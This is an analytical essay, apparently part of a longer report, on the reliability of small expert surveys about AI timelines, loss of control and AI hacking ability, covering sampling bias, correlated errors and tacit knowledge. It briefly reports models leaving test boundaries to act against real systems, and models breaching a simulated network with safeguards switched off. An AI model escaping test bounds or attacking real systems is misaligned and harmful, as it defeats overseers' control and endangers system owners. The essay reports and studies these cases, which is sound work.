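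The middle year counts as the person's best guess. The median best guess was 2032, with 63% of respondents guessing 2032 or earlier and 80% guessing 2035 or earlier. These percentages are shares of respondents, so the survey does not show that officials see a 63% chance of AGI by 2032. A respondent whose best guess is 2032 thinks AGI is as likely to come after that year as by then.

The outer years would show how unsure each person was, but IST gives them only in charts. Two respondents gave their three years in reverse order, which IST corrected. Another 17 gave them in some other impossible order, such as a 10% year later than the 50% year. IST dropped those respondents' outer years but kept their best guesses, although someone who misunderstood two of the three numbers may have misunderstood the third. If all 111 people answered, a majority of the remaining best guesses (between 56% and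 74%) would still be 2032 or earlier without those 17.

Respondents also forecast when AI would go on to surpass humans significantly in all domains. The median year was 2038. The median gap between each respondent's two dates was five years, although the median dates are six years apart. Twenty people said AI would never reach this level. In the open comments, several people rejected AGI as a basis for policy, some because companies have an interest in defining it to suit themselves.

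### A one-in-three chance of losing control

The median respondent put the probability of AI operating outside human control within ten years at 33%. The middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%, and they clustered towards the two ends, so few respondents gave an answer near the median.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues paraphrase this question without giving its exact wording. "Outside human control" could mean a drone that keeps choosing targets after losing its radio link, a software agent that breaks out of a test and runs until somebody notices, or a permanent loss of control over powerful AI. The second has already happened. In July and August 2026, just after the survey closed, AI companies and AISI disclosed several cases in which a model had left the boundaries of a test and acted against real systems. Someone who read the question that way should now answer close to 100%.

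The 33% is a poor guide to how likely officials think an AI catastrophe is, because many respondents probably had something less than disaster in mind. Only 26% thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing over 10 million people before 2050, and most respondents put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%.

Summaries of the survey have overstated its results. Mauro quotes Tkeshelashvili as saying that respondents are "very confident" that AI will operate outside human control within ten years, but half put the chance at about a third or less. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also write that most respondents believe the risk of catastrophe already exceeds what they personally find acceptable. Only 56 people gave definite answers to both questions behind this claim. About 25 put the risk in a higher range than their own limit, 9 put it in the same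 range and 22 put it lower. So 61% put the risk at or above their limit, but fewer than half put it above.

### What respondents said about their own colleagues

IST also asked an open question about the most significant gap in the national security community's understanding of AI. Respondents most often answered that their colleagues underestimate the pace of change. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. Another said some officials wrongly think they have time to plan. Several said colleagues were only now starting conversations that specialists had been having for years.

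Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call the agreement on this point near-universal. But the question was worded as if a gap existed, and most respondents worked on AI, so they may have been comparing their colleagues with themselves. Some respondents gave the opposite answer. One thought that leaders overestimate what AI can do now and underestimate how hard it is to build into military equipment.

Many respondents said the government cannot check what AI companies tell it, because it lacks technical staff and has invested too little in testing. One respondent complained that companies claim everything is possible while their models fail badly in national security settings. Others feared that officials who depend on companies for expertise will let those companies shape policy for profit.

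This complaint suggests that the survey's AGI dates may add little to what outsiders already know. If the government cannot check the companies' claims, most respondents cannot either, so their dates probably rest on the same announcements and public forecasts that everyone else reads. A few may have drawn on classified assessments, but nobody can pick out their answers from the published totals.

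### Other groups' dates

The Forecasting Research Institute, which employs two of the IST report's four authors, also runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Its respondents include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the panel's answers from April and May 2026.

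The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress that it published in April 2025. Its latest forecast is *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

The largest survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, had 2,778 respondents. They answered in late 2023, so the dates they forecast are now mainly of historical interest.

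Lab leaders have tended to name a date or a target without a probability. In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set a goal of having a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. A company's target is partly a promise to investors and staff, so it is weaker evidence than a forecast from someone with no commercial stake.

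| Group | When they answered | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| US national security practitioners (IST) | April 30 to July 15, 2026 | AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains | Median best guess 2032 |
| Experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | April 20 to May 11, 2026 | Most panellists agree that an affordable commercial AI beats 90% of professionals in every non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
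| Superforecasters on the same panel | April 20 to May 11, 2026 | The same | Median 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI Futures Project | November 10, 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | November 10, 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| AI researchers | Late 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance by 2047 |
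| AI researchers | Late 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance by 2116 |
| Anthropic | March 2025 | AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most fields | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | October 2025 | A fully automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 |

More recent statements by AI lab staff concern risk more than timing. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that by August 2026, over 1,000 researchers and engineers at leading AI companies had signed an open letter warning that AI development might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results.

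### Differences that come from definitions

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that their respondents' timelines are close to those of professional forecasters, and cite the AI Futures Project and the forecasting site Metaculus. However, the median among experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is 18 years later than the practitioners'. The two surveys overlapped that spring, so news that came out between them cannot explain the difference.

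The panel's definition of AGI is much stricter. The AI must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each. It must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour it replaces, and more than half of the panel must agree that all this has happened. IST's definition also refers to "all domains", but it sets no test, so each respondent could decide what level of performance was enough.

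The panel's 2050 is also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, to which the median expert gave a probability of 80%. To get the overall chance of AGI by a given year, the conditional chance has to be multiplied by 0.8:

- by 2039: 0.8 × 25% = 20%
- by 2050: 0.8 × 50% = 40%
- by 2065: 0.8 × 75% = 60%

On this rough calculation, the experts' overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s, about 25 years after the practitioners' median.

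The 2023 survey of AI researchers is good evidence that wording alone can move answers this far. Its two questions describe nearly the same state of the world, since a machine that does every task better than people could presumably do every occupation, yet the answers were 69 years apart. The gap between 2032 and 2050 therefore doesn't prove that national security officials expect faster progress than AI experts do, though they may well expect it, given that IST recruited people with an interest in AI policy. The Forecasting Research Institute is well placed to find out by putting the panel's question to IST's respondents.

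### Differences that come from dates

The AI Futures Project's forecasts are much earlier than those of IST's respondents, and definitions do not explain the gap. An AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks is harder to build than one with human-level ability, but the project thinks there may be an even chance of it before 2028. The project gave its forecasts about four months after IST's survey closed, and they had changed a great deal in that time.

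In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead changed their dates for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, then gave a 50% chance that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. By November 10, everyone who wrote the new update thought such an AI would probably arrive in 2027.

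The main reason was a single estimate from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR judged that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, roughly 2 to the power of 0.8. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, such a speed-up had less than a 4% chance of happening by then.

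METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Across that range, the same calculation gives a factor of 1.2 to 2.4. Lifland and colleagues support their conclusion with several extrapolations, most of which point to 2027 and one to mid-2028. But several rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's data about its own work, so they are not independent confirmations. Later in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which presents METR's evidence from publicly available models. They found that the abilities useful for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

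Some of IST's respondents said that their forecasts had moved earlier in recent months, so the same people might give a date before 2032 today. Other groups changed their minds less. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked its members in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026 how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale whose top level is an impact comparable to the rise of humans. Of those who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer. The experts' average rose by 0.2 of a level and the superforecasters' by 0.4.

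The forecasting record so far doesn't support either extreme. The panel has underestimated short-term progress. Its experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR measured 3.1 hours on May 8, before the panel had finished answering. The AI Futures Project expected faster progress in 2025 than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress that year ran at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they raised to about 75% in July 2026. National security practitioners have no comparable record, since IST's survey was the first of its kind.

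### The security polls behind *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* includes a forecast of how well AI companies will protect their models from spies. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) bases parts of that forecast on two anonymous polls of security professionals.

The first poll was held at an AI security workshop in Berkeley, California, in November 2024, and 27 of about 30 people answered. Twenty-one (78%) agreed that a state would most likely steal the weights of a leading AI model from a US company before 2030, four were neutral and two disagreed. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Like IST's 63%, the 78% is a share of people, not a probability. The 21 who agreed thought a theft more likely than not, but the poll did not record how much more likely.

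The other questions were about the highest of RAND's five security levels. A lab at this level could withstand a top-priority operation with about 1,000 people and a budget of up to $1 billion, run by one of the world's most capable states. Seventeen of the 27 agreed that no AI company would reach this level without both legal pressure and government help. Fifteen doubted that a government could get a whole AI project there within six months, even if it made AI security its top defence priority and had over $100 billion to spend.

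The second poll, held over Zoom in January 2025, had ten participants. Dean gives a response rate of 90%, so perhaps only nine answered. This time they gave probabilities. They estimated a 51% chance that a US government project would have at least one spy or coerced person among its 200 top AI researchers, even if it chose them to avoid this, and a 32% chance for a Chinese project. They also estimated a 41.5% chance that a very large US data centre would reach the highest security level before 2028.

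Dean adjusted these answers for his own forecast, in which the leading US lab reaches the highest level by the end of 2027. He says he raised the estimate because the scenario assumes faster AI progress and more government involvement than the participants may have had in mind. The adjustment is reasonable for a scenario, but it makes the published dates Dean's own judgement rather than the view of security professionals.

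### The hacking horizon

Dean also forecast how good AI would be at hacking, using a measure he calls the hacking horizon. An AI with a horizon of 5 hours, for example, can do half of the hacking tasks that would take a top professional team of five people 5 hours, at no greater cost than the team.

Dean extrapolated these numbers from scores on Cybench rather than taking them from the polls. Cybench is the set of capture-the-flag tasks that Murray and colleagues also used, and its hardest task took the fastest human team 25 hours. Dean expected the best AI inside a leading lab to solve every task by December 2026. But contest tasks are clearly specified and always have a solution, whereas a real attacker may have to try about five approaches before one works. He therefore divided 25 by 5 and forecast a hacking horizon of 5 hours for that month.

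Nobody has measured the hacking horizon directly. The closest match is a 2026 study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, which used tests with ten security professionals to establish how long tasks take people. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both released in February, succeeded half the time at tasks that take an expert about three hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. With a larger token budget, the figure was 10.5 hours. Lyptus found that the horizon had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. If that rate held for the ten months to December, the two figures would grow to about 10 and 35 hours.

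Those are hours of one expert's time, while Dean's 5 hours are for a team of five. The forecast is equivalent to 5 hours for a single expert if the work cannot be divided at all, and up to 25 hours if it can be divided perfectly. The extrapolated figures lie within or above that range.

AISI's measurements also suggest that Dean was not too optimistic. AISI uses a stricter standard of 80% success and limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task, which cost far less than a day of an expert's time. Even so, by May the newest models succeeded so often on its longest tasks that the test could no longer measure their limit. However, AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and it timed human experts on only some of its tasks, relying on estimates for the rest.

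The hardest difference to adjust for is the kind of task. Lyptus and AISI gave models tasks with definite solutions, but Dean's definition covers all hacking, including work with a vague goal and no guarantee that a way in exists. If his division by five also applied to the Lyptus tasks, the extrapolated horizons would shrink to 2 and 7 hours, and the forecast might be too high.

A newer test suggests that dividing by five is now too much. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security controls than the institute's earlier ones. Its designers planted no way in, so models had to find weaknesses themselves, which is closer to what a real attacker does. With their safeguards switched off, both Astra models broke into the network in every completed run, while an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. On balance, Dean's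 figure for December 2026 looks about right or somewhat too low.

We can't infer much from this about the rest of Dean's forecast. His predicted horizon grows from 50 minutes in December 2025 to 5 hours in December 2026, doubling every 4.6 months, which is almost exactly the rate that AISI estimated in February 2026. He predicted that it would then rise from 5 hours to 200,000 hours over the following year, doubling about every three and a half weeks. This assumes that AI will by then be speeding up AI research a thousandfold.

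## Selection bias and shared opinion in small expert samples

Surveys and polls of security specialists usually have between nine and about a hundred respondents. Those respondents may think differently from their colleagues, or they may all share the same views and be wrong for the same reason. Recruiting more people in the same way solves neither problem. In their foreword to IST's report, Jack Shanahan and Philip Reiner write that its sample size was designed to keep respondents from being overly biased in either direction, but a bigger sample reduces only random error. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues are more careful in the limitations section, where they say the sample may contain too many people who see AI as an important policy issue.

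### Four filters

A specialist's view reaches the public only if the researcher knows of the specialist and invites them, the specialist agrees to take part, and the researcher asks about something the specialist is allowed to discuss.

Researchers who study AI mostly know people who work on AI, and more than 93% of IST's respondents did such work. People choose that work partly because they think AI matters, so drawing respondents from this group probably raises estimates of what AI can do. If IST's respondents are right that their colleagues underestimate the pace of change, a survey of those colleagues would have produced lower estimates. A researcher who had worked in the exploit trade would know different people, perhaps including many who have never used a model for their work, and drawing respondents from that group could lower estimates.

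Researchers tend to invite acquaintances who have already spoken about AI, because these people are easy to find and likely to have an answer. Specialists who find the subject overblown have usually written nothing about it, so this selection probably raises estimates of AI capabilities. Snowball recruitment, in which participants suggest others, tends to reinforce the first participants' views.

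Some sceptics refuse to take part on principle. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), the report of a survey that Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013, quotes a conference speaker who "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire" and thought it ignored the failure of all work in AI. Busy people also refuse, and they may include those who use the strongest models every day. IST's payment of $150 is unlikely to persuade a successful exploit developer to take part. The direction of the resulting bias is unknown.

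Secrecy excludes people who have seen AI do more than the public knows, such as the cryptographers whom officials briefed in December 2026. It also excludes people who watched an expensive AI system fail inside an intelligence agency. Public estimates could therefore understate the best that AI has done and overstate how well it usually works.

Small selection effects multiply across successive filters. Suppose a community is evenly split on whether AI agents can do a certain job, and believers are 1.3 times as likely as doubters to get through each filter. After four filters there are 1.3⁴, or about 2.9, believers for every doubter, and 74% of respondents say agents can do the job. If one of the four filters, secrecy, instead favours doubters by the same factor, the figure is 63%.

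### Employers, vendors, funders and venues

People with a stake in the answer can overstate or understate what AI can do. An AI lab gains if customers think its models are powerful, but loses if governments think they are dangerous enough to restrict. A penetration tester has a reason to doubt that a model could replace testers, but also a reason to warn clients that attackers now have such a model.

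Security vendors benefit most when both the threat and their products look impressive. To support their own results, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a February 2026 survey of over 1,500 security leaders, in which 96% agreed that AI makes defenders faster. The survey also found that attackers were using AI to overwhelm security teams. Darktrace, which sells AI-based security software, published the survey. Both findings may well be true, but Darktrace would have had little reason to publish the opposite.

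A funder can affect who responds to a survey without influencing any answer. The Future of Life Institute supported IST's survey, so specialists who think the funder is alarmist may have ignored the invitation. A defence contractor selling an AI product would put off a different group. The venue can also affect who takes part. The larger of the two polls behind *AI 2027* took place at a workshop on AI security, where everyone had already decided that the subject was worth travelling for. The same questions might have drawn more dismissive answers at a hacker conference, where people enjoy mocking marketing claims.

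A judgement deserves more weight when it goes against the respondent's own interests, as when a lab employee calls the company's model weak or a tester admits that a model did better than they did.

### What the people who didn't answer could change

In IST's survey, 111 of 350 invited people answered, and 63% of them, or about 70, expected AGI by 2032 or earlier. Nobody knows what the other 239 think, but there are only so many of them:

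- if none of the 239 agree, the share among all 350 is 70/350 = 20%
- if all of them agree, it is (70 + 239)/350 = 88%

These bounds are always as far apart as the share of people who didn't answer, here 68 percentage points. The non-respondents almost certainly don't all think alike, so it is more useful to ask how much they would have to differ from the respondents to overturn the result. For half of the 350 invitees to agree, 105 of the 239 non-respondents (44%) would have to. The claim that most invitees expect AGI by 2032 therefore holds unless non-respondents are at least 19 points less likely to agree than respondents. That is a large gap, but quite possible if sceptics ignored the invitation.

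When response rates are lower, the bounds become so wide that they are almost uninformative. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) also had 111 participants, with an estimated response rate of 10%. If 63% of such a sample said yes, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 6% to 96%. Even the 10% is uncertain, because some participants did not learn of the survey by email. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked 53 people about research priorities in AI reliability and security, and recipients may have forwarded the survey to others. When a link circulates freely, nobody knows how many people saw it, so the bounds cannot be calculated.

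The bounds also don't cover people who were not invited. Suppose 10,000 people qualify as national security practitioners. About 70 of them said yes and 41 said no, so without further assumptions, the share of the whole community who would say yes lies between 0.7% and 99.6%. Any narrower range depends on an argument that IST's contacts resemble the rest of the community.

### Evidence from surveys of AI researchers

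Researchers who have looked for selection effects in large surveys of AI experts have mostly found small ones. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) had a response rate of 21%. Its invitation did not mention the subject, to avoid disproportionately attracting people with strong views. The researchers compared the 406 respondents with a random sample of 399 non-respondents and ruled out a large bias from the demographic characteristics they measured. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), with a response rate of 15%, also limited clues about the subject in its invitation and found no sign of a large bias. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), respondents had fewer influential publications than non-respondents and were more likely to work at universities. Industry researchers, who are more likely to see unreleased models, were therefore somewhat under-represented.

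Müller and Bostrom checked directly for non-response bias by picking 28 non-respondents at random and pressing them by personal email to answer. Three did. Two of them expected human-level AI earlier than both the mean and the median of their group, and the third expected it earlier than the mean but later than the median. These answers don't support the worry that non-respondents expect later dates, but the other 25 didn't reply, and any sceptics who despise the questionnaire were probably among them.

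Demographic checks have a similar weakness, because two researchers with the same job and the same number of citations can disagree completely about AI. Speciality, at least, seems to make little difference to forecast dates. The machine-learning researchers in the 2017 survey gave a median of 2057 for human-level AI. In a separate survey by Walsh that year, AI experts said 2061 and roboticists 2065.

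These mildly reassuring results don't apply to security specialists. The large surveys started from a list of everyone who had published at certain conferences, so the researchers' own contacts had almost no effect on who was invited. No such list exists for exploit developers or intelligence operators, so a study of them can be biased by whom the researchers know and choose to invite, as well as by non-response.

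### Why agreement among colleagues is weak evidence

If all 350 people had responded and given the same answer, IST would know what its contacts think, but they might all still be wrong.

How much their agreement is worth depends on how far their errors are correlated. Let each of *n* experts make an error with variance σ², and let *r* be the correlation between any two experts' errors. When *r* is 0, one expert's mistake tells you nothing about another's, and when it is 1 they all make the same mistake. The sum of the errors contains *n* variances of σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *r*σ², so the variance of the average error is

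[nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] / n² = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

The average of *m* fully independent experts has an error variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts that the panel is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Clemen and Winkler derived this in 1985 in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. As *n* grows, *m* approaches but never exceeds 1/*r*.

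| Correlation between errors | 9 experts | 27 experts | 111 experts | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 27 | 111 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 9.3 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

With a correlation of 0.3, the 27 people in the Berkeley poll count as about three, and so do the 111 in IST's survey.

Nobody has measured how strongly security specialists' judgements about AI are correlated. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, examined 40 panels on other subjects, with 698 experts and 586 questions whose answers later became known. He recorded where each true value fell within each expert's stated range of uncertainty, and found a mean correlation between experts of 0.39. At that correlation, a panel of any size is equivalent to at most 2.6 independent experts. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, report higher figures, such as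 0.60 among 13 managers and sales staff forecasting *Time* magazine's advertising and over 0.8 among economic models. These figures overstate the problem because they measure correlation between forecasts rather than between errors, and even two perfect forecasters would always agree.

Experts' errors are correlated mainly because experts learn from the same things. In Broomell and Budescu's model, the correlation between experts depends most on how far the available pieces of information agree. If they all agree, experts reach the same answer even when they weigh them differently. People who judge AI's hacking ability read the same few AISI reports and company announcements, and members of a high-trust community have also discussed them with one another before any researcher consults them. Admitting newcomers only when a member vouches for them may also select for a shared outlook.

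Agreement among experts doesn't show that a panel is reliable. In Cooke's data, the experts who agreed most with their colleagues tended to be better calibrated than the others if the panel as a whole was well calibrated, and worse calibrated if it wasn't. Cooke concedes that this is hardly surprising, but it means that anyone who treats consensus as a sign of accuracy has to know already whether the panel is well calibrated.

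The formula also shows that adding experts from a second community can help more than adding more from the first. If the correlation within each community is 0.3, doubling a panel of 27 with people from the same community raises it from the equivalent of 3.1 independent experts to 3.2. Three people from that community and three from another are equivalent to 3.75, more than 111 people from either one, if the two groups are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated. No two communities are entirely independent, since crime victims, intelligence analysts and AI testers all read the news. Still, Broomell and Budescu cite Hogarth's finding that adding an expert who lowers the average correlation can help more than adding one who is individually more accurate.

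### Respondent-driven sampling

In 1997 the sociologist Douglas Heckathorn proposed a method for sampling groups that have no membership list, such as drug users. *Respondent-Driven Sampling* (Gile and Handcock, 2009) describes how it works. The researcher starts with a few members of the group, called seeds, and gives each a few coupons to pass on to others. The number of coupons is limited, usually to three, so that one popular person cannot fill the sample with friends. Recruits who take part receive coupons of their own. People earn money for answering and for each successful recruit.

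People with many contacts are more likely to receive a coupon, so each participant also reports the number of members they know, *d*. The researcher gives each answer a weight of 1/*d*. With *y* equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no,

estimated share = Σ(yᵢ/dᵢ) / Σ(1/dᵢ)

If two penetration testers who each know 20 others believe AI can do their job, and one who knows five others does not, the raw share who believe it is 67%. When each answer is weighted by the inverse of the number of others the tester knows, the share is (1/20 + 1/20) / (1/20 + 1/20 + 1/5), or 33%.

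The choice of seeds should matter less as the chain of recruits lengthens. *Measuring transnational social fields through binational link-tracing sampling* summarises Heckathorn's claim that the seeds' influence disappears after about four waves. Gile and Handcock found in simulations that the usual number of waves is probably too small to guarantee this, especially if the population is divided into cliques.

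The mathematics assumes, among other things, that participants choose recruits at random from their contacts, that everyone chosen takes part, that participants report their number of contacts accurately, and that the same person can enter the sample more than once. *The Sensitivity of Respondent-driven Sampling Method* (2010) warns that real studies do not easily meet such assumptions. Most of them would fail in high-trust communities, where members pass sensitive requests to people they trust rather than to random contacts. If there are only a few hundred leading exploit developers, a sample of 100 is a large share of the population, and Gile and Handcock show that the estimates can then be badly biased. An intelligence operator may not be free to say how many colleagues they know, and a record of who recruited whom would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service.

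Respondent-driven sampling gives imprecise estimates even when all its assumptions hold. Goel and Salganik (2010), in *Assessing respondent-driven sampling*, simulated the method on 85 real social networks, one of people at high risk of HIV and 84 of school pupils. The estimates were right on average, but their variance was typically 11 times that of a simple random sample in the first network and 5.9 times in the school networks. With variance that high, a sample of 111 specialists would be about as precise as a simple random sample of 10 or 19. The 95% confidence intervals typically contained the true value only 52% of the time in the first network and 62% in the school networks.

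Researchers have used the method on jazz musicians, whose profession has no membership list. It might also suit penetration testers, who are numerous and fairly open, but it is a poor fit for intelligence services. It can improve an estimate of what a community believes, but it cannot correct errors that the whole community shares.

### Cheaper remedies

Quotas by employer and speciality guarantee that certain groups are represented, but not that their members on the panel are typical. Invitations alone also don't fill the quotas. *Expert Survey* approached roughly equal numbers of specialists in each category, but some categories got far fewer responses. Quotas probably help most when they are based on the kinds of evidence people have seen. If a panel reserves places for people who have tested a restricted model, people who have investigated real intrusions and people who have written exploits,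 its members' errors will be less correlated than those of a panel that balances government against industry.

Recruiting known sceptics brings in arguments that a like-minded panel would miss, but it makes percentages meaningless because they then depend on how many sceptics the researchers invite. In the Berkeley poll, 21 of 27 people (78%) agreed that a state would probably steal a leading AI model before 2030. If the poll had included ten more people who all disagreed, the figure would have been 57%, and with 30 more it would have been 37%. Researchers who recruit people for their opinions should explain why in print and leave those people out of the count.

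Researchers can easily publish the make-up of their invitation list without identifying anyone, provided the categories are broad. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) did this for a survey that 76 of 303 targeted experts answered. People from non-profit organisations made up 34.0% of those targeted and 39.5% of those who answered, while AI safety experts made up 35.6% and 38.2%. Readers can correct for such gaps. For example, if 80% of the non-profit group and 50% of everyone else supported a measure, restoring the intended proportions would lower total support only from 62% to 60%. A larger bias could remain undetected within the groups if the most worried person in each organisation was the one who replied.

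Comparing early with late responders assumes that people who answer only after several reminders resemble those who never answer. But because AI is changing fast, late responders have also seen more news. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, in the middle of IST's survey, so a difference between May's answers and July's could reflect the new model rather than reluctance to respond. Sending the invitations in random batches, weeks apart, would separate the two effects, because slow responders from one batch would answer in the same week as quick responders from a later one.

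### The case for choosing people on purpose

All these remedies aim to make a sample resemble a population, which is the wrong aim if hardly anyone in the population knows the answer. Suppose a million people work in computer security and 300 of them could judge whether a model's new exploit would work against a current phone. A random sample of 1,000 would contain, on average, 0.3 of those people, so it would measure only what the profession has heard. A purposive sample, in which the researcher picks people because of what they know, could include five of the 300. Anthropic took this approach when it asked a panel of outside cryptographers to assess its lattice results.

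Cooke advises, "If you want better forecasts look for better experts not bigger crowds." When he averaged the best guesses of everyone in each of his 40 panels, the mean error was over 23,000 times the true value, because of a few wild guesses about tiny quantities. Using only the best-calibrated expert in each panel cut it to 6.3 times. This comparison favours the expert, because Cooke chose that person using the answers to the same questions. In an overlapping set of 49 panels, pooling all the experts' full probability distributions with equal weights gave a mean error of 3.8, and weighting them by performance gave 2.2. Much of the gain evidently comes from better pooling. Duke Fuqua's *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?* describes a compromise, the "select crowd", which averages only the people with the best past record. Few security specialists have a record by which to rank them.

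A purposive sample can support some claims but not others. One reliable witness can establish that an AI agent broke into a defended network, even if the witness is untypical. A purposive sample is less reliable for estimating how often such agents succeed, because people who saw a success are more likely to come forward, and it cannot show what most specialists believe. A report based on one should therefore avoid percentages. For example, "Four of the five people who ran the model against a defended network saw it get in" is much more informative than "80% of experts agree".

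The researcher should also set the criteria for choosing experts before hearing anyone's opinion, publish them, and draw the experts from places that don't share evidence with each other. The choice of experts is still the weak point, because a researcher who cannot judge exploits has to rely on reputation to find people who can. In a small community, that reputation depends on the same colleagues whose shared errors the researcher was trying to avoid.

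## Tacit expertise and how to verify it

A researcher who cannot judge an exploit might ask its developer how they knew where to look. Even an excellent developer may give a vague answer, because much of the work depends on tacit knowledge, the skill and experience that people cannot fully write down.

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who had moved to Britain and feared that governments would take control of science. "We can know more than we can tell," Polanyi observed, and he hoped this would protect science, since no state could seize such knowledge. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* gives the example of cyclotrons, early machines for smashing atoms. The laboratory that invented them published many papers, but other laboratories often couldn't build one without hiring somebody who had worked there. Today companies sell particle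 accelerators, so equipment can replace some of the skill.

Polanyi thought of tacit knowledge as personal. The sociologists Collins and Evans (2015) argue in *Expertise Revisited I* that it belongs to communities, and that newcomers absorb it by spending a long time among people who have it.

Some tacit expertise is unwritten only because nobody has asked the right questions. Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) describes nurses who could tell that a newborn had a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how they knew, but researchers asked them about particular cases and found a set of signs, some of them missing from the medical literature. Similarly, a penetration tester will probably reveal more when asked about the last three networks they failed to enter than when asked what makes a network secure.

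### The weapons designers

The best-known study of tacit knowledge in a secret profession is MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They argued that if design work stopped and the designers trained no successors, the world would "in an important (though qualified) sense" have uninvented the bomb. The physics would still be in textbooks, but anyone who wanted nuclear weapons again would have to relearn the skills by trial and error.

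Part of their evidence comes from interviews with designers at the two American weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, which MacKenzie quotes at length in *Knowing Machines*. One designer tried to put everything into a classified textbook but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic". New recruits with a background in physics took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. According to one interviewee, the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. The laboratories had some of the world's fastest computers, but experienced designers still had to judge when to believe the results.

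The rest of the evidence is historical, and it suggests that documents alone are not enough to build a nuclear bomb. The Soviet Union had a spy's detailed description of an American design, and Stalin gave the project top priority. If documents were enough, the Soviets should have finished much faster than the Americans did, but they took four years, slightly longer than the original project. Livermore opened in 1952 with formal access to what Los Alamos had written down, and its first two tests failed.

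MacKenzie and Spinardi raise several good objections. Some of the testimony came from a campaign against a ban on nuclear testing, and the designers had an interest in appearing irreplaceable. The designers also worked on very sophisticated weapons, and simpler ones depend less on fine judgement. In their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that people prepared to take short cuts might make a crude device reasonably quickly.

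The historical comparisons are also confounded by other factors. The Soviet Union had to create an entire industry in a country devastated by the war, and Livermore failed partly because it chose to try new designs instead of copying old ones. The first tests by other countries all seem to have worked, although most of them had little personal contact with earlier teams. MacKenzie concedes that this counts against a strong version of the argument.

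Dennis draws a more modest conclusion that fits the evidence better: a programme without tacit knowledge fails more often at first, costs more and takes longer, but doesn't necessarily stop. Later work also treats tacit knowledge as one factor among several. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) lists its erosion alongside the loss of materials and institutions. *Nuclear Weapons Experts* (Spinardi, 1998) adds that people who disagree about which tacit knowledge matters tend to take positions that match their interests.

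Penetration testers who say that AI lacks their feel for a network may, like the designers, be right, but they also have a livelihood to defend. Their claim is easy to test, unlike the designers', because somebody can have the AI try to break into a network.

### Doing the work and talking about it

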